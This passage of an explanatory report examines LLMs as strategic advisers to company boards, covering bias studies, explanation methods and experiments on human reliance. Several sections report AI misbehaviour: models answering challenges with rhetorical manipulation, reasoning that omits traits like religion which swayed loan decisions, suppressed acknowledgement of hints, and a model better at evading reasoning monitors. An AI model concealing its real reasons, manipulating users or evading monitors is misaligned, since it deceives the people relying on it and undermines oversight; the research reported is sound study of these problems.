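When it recommends low costs instead, the chance that low costs are right rises from 30 to 44 per cent. Differentiation would still be slightly more likely to be right, but the board would have a reason to investigate further, which the first adviser can never give it.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, suspected that LLMs favour AI. They asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to invest in, study, work in or found a company in, and 75 per cent of the lists included something related to AI, usually in first place. The lists alone don't show bias, because these questions have no known right answer and AI may have been a good choice. But they also asked the models to estimate salaries, which they could check. The models overestimated the salaries of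 AI jobs by 11 per cent, and those of closely matched jobs outside AI by only 3.5 per cent.

The researchers then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent, while the real AI jobs paid 2.7 per cent more than their matches. All 11 models overestimated pay for AI jobs by more than for other jobs. The models had no web search and used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so a firm that uses both might see a smaller error. Still, the same bias could affect an LLM's answer when a board asks whether to spend €10 million on AI or on a new foundry.

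### Executives forecast Nvidia's share price

People can also use AI advice badly. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives a recent share price chart for Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most AI. Each person privately forecast what the price would be in a month. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

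Executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, and the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give prices with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence.

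With 300 participants, the study provides good evidence about how executives revised their forecasts, but it scored their accuracy against a single share price on a single day. Both groups began with similar forecasts, and a price about $1.46 above that starting point would have been equally far from both groups' revised averages. At any higher price, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer, and the headline might have been that AI improves executives' forecasts.

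One group also had an AI system but no colleagues, while the other had colleagues but no AI, so talking to people may have made the difference. The researchers recommend combining AI with discussion among colleagues, which sounds sensible, but they did not test it. The version of ChatGPT in the study had no live market data, which most executives could now give it.

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the optimism came from the model. In the study, LLMs forecast the returns of many shares from their past returns. The models expected recent trends to continue, although individual shares tend to reverse over short periods. Their forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. According to Markus’ Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), the models could explain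 these biases when asked, but better prompts only modestly reduced their reliance on past returns. The pump maker's board could have the same problem if it gave an LLM five good years of the competitor's sales and asked it to forecast the next five.

### What happened to businesses with an AI adviser

The most direct evidence on business results comes from small firms in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 entrepreneurs who ran businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet shops. The typical entrepreneur was 26 and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly assigned some to receive a GPT-4-based adviser they could message on WhatsApp, and the rest to receive a standard business guide. They gave the adviser information about Kenyan small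 businesses so that it would suggest borrowing from a local savings group instead of approaching venture capitalists.

Over the next two months, the entrepreneurs reported their sales and profits in four surveys. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.16, which rules out an average gain as large as the roughly half a standard deviation that other experiments have found for writing and customer support.

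The average combines different results for weaker and stronger businesses. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing worse than the median earned nearly 10 per cent less with the adviser than similar entrepreneurs with the guide. Those above the median earned about 15 per cent more with the adviser, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The difference between the two groups is statistically clear, and the researchers had planned the comparison in advance.

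The researchers have changed their explanation for the gap. In the 2024 draft, they wrote that the weaker entrepreneurs did worse because they had asked for help with harder problems. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, finds no such difference in the questions or in the advice. It attributes the gap to which suggestions the entrepreneurs chose to carry out. The adviser gave three to five suggestions in each reply, so users had many to choose from.

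If the later explanation is right, the value of AI advice depends heavily on the recipient's judgement. The accelerator study suggested instead that an LLM helps weaker entrepreneurs most. Both can be true, because GPT-3.5 could turn a weak plan into a decent one on paper, but nobody then had to decide which parts to carry out. The Kenyan result is more relevant to a board, although a poultry farm is very different from a €120 million acquisition and two months is too short to show the effects of most strategic choices.

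Newer field experiments with start-ups examine firms' use of AI rather than the quality of its advice on strategy. To test whether firms benefit from learning where to use AI, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, told some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around it. Those start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for AI, particularly in product development and strategy. The same three researchers registered a second trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), which varies how much people building a new company know about AI and how strongly they are encouraged to use it. It is due to run until the end of December 2026.

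A business simulation can show the results of strategic decisions sooner than a real company can. heise online's *AI as boss* describes one from the University of Cambridge's business school, in which GPT-4o was compared with 344 people in making strategic decisions for a company. GPT-4o did better on many of the key figures but coped badly with unexpected events, which is when a board most needs good advice. It may also have been good at exploiting the simulation's fixed, programmed rules, which a real market doesn't have.

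### Missing facts, learned preferences and confident tone

An LLM may give poor strategic advice because it lacked a relevant fact or because its training left it with a preference for certain answers. A confident tone makes people less likely to notice either problem, though it does not make the advice itself worse. It helps to distinguish the three, because a firm that corrects one may not correct the others.

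A model can lack even published facts. Boing Boing's *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks* describes a study by Charles Wang of Harvard Business School, who had ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek assess about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5 per cent higher than DeepSeek's, and its errors were 13 per cent larger. The explanation offered is that Chinese media had published a lot of negative news about these companies, but ChatGPT's training data contained little of it. Readers could not have detected this gap from the forecasts alone, because an analysis can look complete even when relevant news is missing.

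Missing facts are the easiest fault to fix once someone notices them. A model with web search can find recent news, and the sales director can tell it that the competitor's largest customer may leave. A learned preference is harder to correct, as the limited effect of adding company details shows. If the LLM favours acquisitions that promise long-term growth, it may take the news about the customer into account, lower its sales forecast and still recommend the purchase. Romasanta and colleagues advise executives to counteract such preferences. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary suggests asking for the strongest case for the less fashionable option, which for the pump maker might be to stay small and cut costs.

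People usually treat a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, which can mislead them badly when the advice comes from an LLM. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports a test in which chatbots were asked to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches. Gemini predicted it would get about 10 right, but it averaged fewer than one. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got more than 14 right. Recognising sketches has little to do with strategy, but the test shows how wrong a model's estimate of its own accuracy can be.

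Challenging the model may not help either. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. When they questioned an LLM's analysis, its replies defended the analysis more forcefully instead of reconsidering it, adding appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. A director who asks "Are you sure?" may get more argument but no new information about the acquisition. It would be better to ask for a specific fact that the director can check elsewhere, such as the share of the competitor's sales that comes from its largest customer.

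Newer models will probably reduce some of these faults more than others. The evidence on business plans comes from GPT-3.5 and that on real profits from GPT-4, both far behind the models companies now use. A stronger model that can search the web should miss fewer published facts and write better plans. Learned preferences may last longer, since GPT-5 was among the models that Romasanta and colleagues tested. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports a trade-off between a model's intelligence and its resistance to influences other than evidence. It adds that such biases come from training objectives, which are in principle design choices, so developers could reduce them if they made it a priority.

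## What can an explanation show about an AI recommendation?

A board that suspects an AI recommendation reflects a learned preference or overlooks a fact will ask for the reasons, and which answer is useful depends on who is asking. The pump maker's chief executive must decide whether to spend €120 million and wants to know which assumptions the recommendation rests on. The analyst who tests the system looks for faults, such as a forecast that changes when someone reorders the columns of a spreadsheet. An engineer whose factory would close after the merger wants to know why that factory was chosen and what could still save it. An auditor must later establish whether the recorded reasons match what the system did.

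The analyst, engineer, chief executive and auditor can rarely all use the same explanation. A list of 40 numerical weights may help the analyst, but the engineer can't use it. A one-page summary may satisfy the chief executive but give the auditor nothing to test. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in health care. A system that recommends a dosage change might show that the patient's age contributed +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. Specialists can use these scores to validate the model, but a practitioner needs to know why the change makes medical sense for this patient.

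Meske and colleagues propose that generative AI should write explanations of the latter sort. They base this partly on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts, so the evidence is thin and includes no executives. They also ask how to keep such explanations faithful to what produced the output. A fluent account in the reader's own terms can make sense and still misdescribe what the system did, so the explanation an executive likes best may be the hardest to check.

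### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs produce its output. The pump maker could give each possible target three points for making the same type of pump, two if no customer accounts for more than a fifth of sales, and one for being profitable, then investigate any company that scores at least five. Anyone can see that a company with one dominant customer will never pass, since it can score at most four. The chief executive, the analyst, the engineer and the auditor can all read the same rule, though each may want something added to it.

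A rule can be readable and still be wrong. The points may come from poor data, and this scorecard doesn't account for a dominant customer mattering less if it has signed a ten-year contract. But a director can notice that omission by reading the scorecard. Nobody can do the same with a neural network, which may combine its inputs through millions of numerical weights, so analysts use separate methods to explain its output afterwards.

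### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

One such method, feature attribution, gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit for a forecast. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. SHAP, the software that produces scores like those in the dosage example, applies Shapley values to models.

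Suppose a model forecasts the profit margin that the pump maker would earn in a new market. The forecast is 10 per cent without data on the market's growth or the strength of rivalry there, 14 per cent with data on growth alone, 8 per cent with data on rivalry alone, and 15 per cent with both. Together the two features raise the forecast by five percentage points. How much each one adds depends on which is included first, so the method calculates each feature's contribution in both orders and takes the average.

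| Order | Credit to growth | Credit to rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth first | 14 − 10 = +4 | 15 − 14 = +1 |
| Rivalry first | 15 − 8 = +7 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Average | +5.5 | −0.5 |

The general formula does the same for any number of features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is any group of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's forecast using only the features in $S$. The bracket is how much the forecast changes when feature $i$ is added to that group, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly that group comes before $i$. With 20 features there are about a million possible groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

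The averages can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. Strong rivalry lowers the forecast by two points when the model has no information about growth and raises it by one when it does, perhaps because demand exceeded supply in the crowded, fast-growing markets in the data. An executive who sees the average of −0.5 will probably conclude that rivalry hardly matters.

The starting point of 10 per cent also depends on which cases the analyst chooses for comparison. Most models need a value for every input, so the software imitates not knowing the growth rate by filling in values from those cases. Using all manufacturers gives a different starting point from using only pump makers, so two analysts can report different credits for the same forecast.

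### What the credits leave out

The +5.5 shows that the growth figure raised the forecast, but not that growth raises margins. The growing markets in the data may have had strict safety rules that kept out cheap imports, and those rules may have produced the margins. If so, the pump maker could enter a fast-growing market without such rules and earn nothing extra. An executive can't learn from attribution alone what would happen to the margin if growth slowed, because that depends on cause and effect.

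Readers also can't tell from the credits whether the model's training data fit the market in question. A model trained on kitchen appliance makers' data from a period of low interest rates might produce the same +5.5 and −0.5 as one trained on pump makers' data from last year.

The credits also give no sign of a fact missing from the model's inputs. If the model has no input for customers' plans, the news that the competitor's largest customer may leave gets no credit. The credits for the other features still add up, by construction, to the whole difference between the model's output and the starting point, so the explanation looks complete even when the decisive fact is missing.

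### The smallest change that would reverse the advice

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to different advice. If $x$ stands for the facts of the case, $f(x)$ for the advice and $d$ for a measure of distance between two sets of facts, the task is to find the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

In a simple invented case, the system adds the competitor's annual profit of €9 million to expected savings of €6 million and multiplies the sum by nine. This values the competitor at €135 million, so the system recommends buying at €120 million. The advice would be reversed by any of these changes:

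| What changes | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual savings | €6.0m | just under €4.3m | −28% |
| Competitor's annual profit | €9.0m | just under €7.3m | −19% |
| Price | €120m | just over €135m | +12.5% |

The smallest change depends on how distance is measured. In percentages it is the change in price, but in euros it is the fall in savings or profit. A director may care more about which change is likely. If the competitor's largest customer brings in €2 million of profit a year, the sales director can see that losing that customer would reverse the recommendation. Unlike a list of credits, a counterfactual can therefore connect the advice to private information that the system did not have.

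A counterfactual given to someone affected by a decision should also describe a change they can make. A rejected loan applicant can act on being told that €3,000 less debt would have been enough, but not on being told that they would have been approved if they were ten years younger. Counterfactuals also describe only how the system would respond to different inputs, not whether those inputs are realistic. The board may learn that the system would still recommend the purchase with savings of €4.4 million without learning whether the factories can save that much.

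An LLM's account of what would have changed its answer is unreliable. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mayne and colleagues in which LLMs, asked for the smallest change to the input that would alter their answer, changed either too much or too little. It is safer to change one figure in the prompt and run the question several times with both the original and the new figure, because answers vary between runs.

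### Past cases and stated confidence

A system can also explain its advice by listing the past acquisitions most similar to the one under consideration, with their results. Executives already argue from precedent, and they may spot a difference that the system ignored, such as that the buyer in the closest case already shared a site with its target. The weakness of this method is that the list depends on how similarity is measured. The three nearest cases might all be successes if ranked by size and industry, but all failures if ranked by dependence on one customer. An auditor would therefore want to know who chose the ranking criteria and when.

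Readers can use a stated confidence level to judge how far to rely on a recommendation, but it does not show the basis for the recommendation. A forecast margin of 15 per cent is more reliable if the likely range is 13 to 17 per cent than if it is −5 to 35 per cent. Confidence is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the recommendations that a system gives with 80 per cent confidence turn out to be right. A lender can check this on thousands of loans, but checking it on ten acquisitions is nearly impossible, because a system that is right only 60 per cent of the time would still have about a 17 per cent chance of getting at least eight of them right.

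### Whether an LLM's reasons are the real ones

LLMs can give reasons for their advice and cite sources. The pump maker's analyst can check whether a cited market report exists and forecasts growth of 6 per cent. This is a useful test of the claims, but it doesn't show whether they led to the recommendation. An LLM with a learned preference for growth could recommend the purchase because of that preference and still give accurate, well-sourced reasons.

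Many models now write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the answer can draw on this reasoning, the chain of thought is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a justification written afterwards. But it may leave out some of what affected the answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the traits that affect LLMs' decisions appear in their stated reasoning. They had seven LLMs, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, decide whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. For each application, they made two versions that differed in one trait, such as the applicant's gender, and compared the decisions. They looked for traits that shifted decisions by more than chance but appeared as a factor in the reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

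Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for the rejection treated the applicant's debt, relative to income, as an insurmountable problem, while its reasoning for the approval treated the same debt as outweighed by a good credit record. Religion appeared in neither explanation. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

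In hiring, such unmentioned traits shifted decisions by about three to five points. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names that suggested they were Black. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such traits much more often, which makes their influence easier to find but doesn't remove it. Its reasoning mentioned one trait related to race in 67.5 per cent of ordinary cases, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1.

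The loan and university applications were synthetic, and changing a name can alter more than one impression at once. The researchers' filter for such cases was imperfect. The decisions were also repeated yes-or-no choices, not strategic ones, and repetition makes a small effect easier to detect. An effect of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about 93 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. If the pump maker ran two versions of its question 20 times each, the same effect would produce an expected difference of less than one answer. The board could not detect that, and reading the reasoning would probably not reveal it either.

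In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice exam questions with hints pointing to a particular answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the average was 53.9 per cent. If a chairman's opinion in the prompt sways the advice in a similar way, the reasoning may well not mention it.

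Young also counted keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases and the answer in about 28.6 per cent. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, an executive who reads only the answer misses many of these acknowledgements, and many commercial systems show users only a summary of the reasoning. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the study is a single-author preprint. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

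Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls the behavioural evidence of unfaithful reasoning "by now extensive", and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and that counting mentions is therefore misleading. The objection has some merit, because no explanation lists every influence. But the paper's experiments used three small or medium-sized models. The objection also fits the loan example badly, because the debt given as the reason was identical in both applications and so cannot explain why the decisions differed.

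It is also unclear whether training models to reason at length solves the problem. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influence them. But on a loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unmentioned influences in a reasoning model as in a similar model without that training, although the influences were not the same.

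Developers have also become more cautious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that Astra is better able to control what appears in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. It concluded that developers need ways of auditing models besides reading their reasoning.

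These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Monitorability also differs from faithfulness, since reasoning can omit many harmless influences and still reveal a sabotage attempt. The decline in monitorability therefore doesn't show that Astra gives worse reasons for its business advice, but it does mean that a company shouldn't assume each new model's visible reasoning will be more reliable than the last model's.

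### Simple models from the start, or explanations afterwards

If explanations can be wrong about what a system did, a firm might prefer a system that needs none. In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black box models, whose workings people cannot follow, for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it in some cases, since otherwise the explanation could replace the model. In those cases someone gets a false reason, and nobody knows who without further testing. People can follow an interpretable model directly, so they don't need a separate explanation that might differ from it.

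Those who prefer to explain complex models afterwards can reply that such models sometimes predict better, and that a clear reason doesn't make a bad decision good. Some tasks also have no simpler alternative, since a scorecard can't read 300 annual reports. And an imperfect explanation can still help an analyst find a fault, which is a common use of feature attribution.

The two sides may agree more than they seem to, because the reply holds only where the complex model is better, and that can be measured for each task.

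### The cost of explanation

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, measured it for a retailer's coupons, prompted partly by European rules on explaining automated decisions. In 2003 an American retailer that sold mainly electronics mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers. The random assignment let Zhang estimate what the retailer would have earned in December under any rule for choosing recipients. He assumed a profit margin of 45 per cent on sales and postage of 37 cents.

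Zhang calls a rule comprehensible if it is transparent, complete and conversational. A transparent rule is easy to understand as it stands. A complete rule is the actual policy applied to everybody, not a summary of a more complicated one. A conversational rule is short enough for a sales assistant to say to a customer, which Zhang takes to mean a sentence with at most five conditions. This is stricter than most definitions of an interpretable model, since a large decision tree can be transparent and complete but too long to say to a customer.

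Zhang's main rule has three conditions. The retailer should send a coupon to customers who bought many items at Christmas over the past two years and did not spend heavily in spring, or who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. Zhang compared the rule with several complex models on customers whose data he had held back.

| How the retailer chooses recipients | Expected profit per customer |
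|---|---|
| Neural network, the best of the complex models | $3.03 |
| Three-condition rule learned from the data | $2.80 |
| Causal forest, another complex model | $2.78 |
| Three-condition rule fitted to imitate the network | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

The comprehensible rule earned 23 cents (7.5 per cent) less per customer than the network, a gap Zhang calls the cost of explanation. The gap is smaller than the standard error of either estimate (24 cents for the network and 27 for the rule), and Zhang notes that it is no longer statistically significant once the rule has about three conditions. The rule earned no less than the causal forest. Zhang chose the network because it did best on the held-back customers, and a method chosen this way has usually benefited a little from chance.

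The rule that imitated the network bears directly on the dispute because explaining a black box often means fitting a simple model to its output. The simple model then copies what the black box gets wrong as well as what it gets right. Zhang shows mathematically that, on the data used to choose it, a rule chosen this way can't earn more than the best rule of the same length learned directly. The 21-cent difference between the two rules in the table is weaker evidence, because Zhang had to split his training data between the network and the rule that imitated it, leaving each with half as much.

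The network and the directly learned rule also chose largely different customers. Each chose about 18 per cent of customers, but only about a third of those the network chose were also on the rule's list. The two agreed on 75.9 per cent of all decisions, compared with about 70 per cent for two random lists of that length, which would agree that often because both leave most customers out. A retailer that used the network and quoted the rule as its reason would therefore give many customers a false explanation, even though the network and the rule earn similar profits.

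The 7.5 per cent figure comes from one coupon, one shop and one month. Zhang thinks the simple rule did well because customers did not differ much in how they responded to the offer, and expects complex models to outperform it by a wider margin where people differ more or where there is more data. The figure also covers only short-term profit. A rule that customers understand may earn their goodwill, or it may show competitors which customers are worth pursuing.

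For smaller questions such as price rises, the pump maker probably loses no accuracy by choosing a short rule that its directors can read. It has only a dozen past price rises to learn from, which is too little data for a complex model to find patterns that the rule would miss. The firm doesn't have this choice for the acquisition, because two past purchases are too few for either kind of model. An LLM can read the competitor's accounts, but it is a black box. The board can learn most about the LLM's advice by changing the inputs one at a time and seeing when the advice changes.

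## Do explanations lead people to decide better?

An explanation can change how well people understand an AI system, how much they trust it, how often they accept its advice and how good their decisions are. To test understanding, researchers ask people to predict what the system will recommend. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and acceptance by counting how often people follow the advice. To judge the decisions, they need to know the right answers.

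Explanations can improve one outcome without improving the others. Suppose a lender's AI gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, the loan officers follow 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 80 applications correctly. With explanations, they follow 75 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. They accept 90 recommendations instead of 80 but still decide 80 applications correctly, because under-reliance falls by five applications and over-reliance rises by five.

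### Why Tapestry's staff overruled the model they could follow

Allocators at Tapestry, the New York company behind Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, decide how many units of each product to send to each shop. If they send too few, the shop runs out and loses sales. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, compared two models that recommend these quantities. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the recommendations for half of the decisions in the field experiment came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which an allocator could work out on a calculator. The rest came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales plus promotions and holidays, and the allocators couldn't follow how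 it worked.

The allocators accepted the complex model's recommendations more often than the simple model's, and got better results with the complex model. Even where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue. Brown reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two developers. When a recommendation from the simple model surprised the allocators, they looked for the reason, made up a story connecting the inputs to the output, and overruled the model. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators thought they understood the process better than they did.

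In an invented example, a handbag sold 8, 10 and 12 units in the last three weeks. A model weights these weeks at 20, 30 and 50 per cent, which gives an average of 10.6, and recommends sending 11. An allocator who had already planned to send 15 sees that an average lags behind rising sales, and sends 15. The allocator is right about averages, but the rise in sales may be due to chance. If a neural network had recommended the same 11 bags, the allocator could not have seen how it reached that number and would have had no method to criticise.

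The interviews also showed that the allocators knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the complex model. Brown quotes the researchers as attributing the higher acceptance to this involvement combined with nobody being able to interrogate the model.

The experiment can't show that interpretability alone lowered acceptance, because the simple model also had less data. An allocator who overruled it because of a holiday the following week was adding information that the complex model already had but the simple one lacked, so some of the extra overrides may have been sensible. Allocators may also have thought that a three-week average was too crude for the job. According to *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, the company was replacing the simple model with the complex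 one at the time, so the allocators may have remembered the simple model's past mistakes.

The study is a working paper. Georgetown University reports that Harvard Business Review published an article based on it. That article will have brought the finding to many managers, but it does not replace peer review.

Brown's advice to involve respected peers in developing and testing a system is easy to put into practice. The pump maker could have its sales director and factory managers try the system before the board uses it. But colleagues' approval would make people more willing to accept a bad system as well as a good one, so the testers need to be free to reject it.

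### The same recommendations with different explanations

Altintas and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids most of these problems, because everyone who had an AI adviser got recommendations from the same algorithm. Participants recruited online acted as managers of a bread shop and decided how many loaves to order each day without knowing the demand. In each of 30 rounds, they chose a quantity, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their own figure or switched. Some received only general information about AI. Others learned why the algorithm worked as it did, how it calculated its recommendations step by step, or both.

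| What participants learned about the algorithm | Rounds in which they followed it | Trust afterwards, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| The reasoning behind its design | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both | 35.7% | 4.33 |

People who received the fullest explanation followed the algorithm least, although they did not report trusting it less. The difference from the group that learned nothing specific is statistically clear for them, but borderline for people who were given only the calculation. From participants' comments, Altintas and colleagues conclude that people who could reproduce the calculation came to believe they could do better than the algorithm. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than it did.

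Trust and acceptance also moved in opposite directions when demand was less predictable. Participants who faced large swings in demand followed the algorithm in 48 per cent of rounds, compared with 38 per cent for those with steady demand, but rated their trust in it one point lower. They may have trusted their own judgement even less than the algorithm. A firm that surveyed its managers' trust in an AI system could easily misjudge how much they use it.

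The bread experiment supports the Tapestry researchers' account of overconfidence, and its result can't be due to colleagues' endorsement or differences in data. But it doesn't show that explaining a method always lowers acceptance. In the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the formula, including how much each feature added to the price, and others saw only the prediction. The formula used either two features or eight, but the predictions were the same in every version.

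In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, even though the model's estimates were better than their own. The last two of the 12 apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who could see a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes.

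Information overload seems to have been the reason. When a note on the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference in spotting mistakes almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those with the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. A board paper that lists all 40 assumptions behind an acquisition could overload directors in the same way. They might benefit more from a note, placed before the forecast, that the competitor depends on one customer far more than most companies its size do.

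### Reasons that make people agree

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) noticed that in nearly all of them the AI was much more accurate than the participants and would have done better alone. In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise when the AI is wrong.

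Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that mattered most to the AI's answer, and for the LSAT it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

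In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people judging beer reviews were right 82 per cent of the time alone, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone, which is called complementarity. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they reached 88 per cent, and explanations produced no clear gain in the other two tasks either. With the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried adding an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed less with those recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

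In the beer task, 70 per cent of those who saw the best explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A company that picks a system because its users rate it highly may therefore pay for explanations that do not improve its decisions.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 people to predict either someone's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants had no AI, an AI's prediction, or a prediction and a rule that explained it. Seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate about income, but adding the rule brought no significant further gain. For reoffending, neither the AI nor the rule made a clear difference.

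Following wrong advice is not always a mistake, because a reasonable person may have had no way to know that it was wrong. Suppose a loan officer thinks a borrower is 60 per cent likely to repay, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time predicts a default. If the officer's view and the model's errors are independent, the chance of repayment falls to

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.1}{0.6\times 0.1+0.4\times 0.9}\approx 14\%$$

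The officer should refuse the loan, even though the model will sometimes be wrong. Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, used a benchmark of this kind, which accounts for people's prior beliefs. Interpretable models still led people to rely on the advice more than was reasonable, and the excess varied between models that seemed equally easy to interpret. This result comes from a workshop paper, but it counters the objection that over-reliance is a judgement made only in hindsight.

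In the experiment closest to a strategic decision, people given an AI's recommendations with written reasons followed the AI more than people given only the recommendations, but chose no better. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 people screen 48 early-stage innovations alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons. Across about 3,000 decisions, people with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations than people working alone, especially when it advised rejection. Both AI groups also screened better than people working alone, judged against experts' in-depth evaluations.

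Lane and colleagues also warn that written reasons may lead people to reject more of the promising ideas. For a pump maker with a list of 300 targets, rejecting promising ones could matter more than average accuracy. But the study's standard was still experts' opinion, not whether the innovations succeeded.

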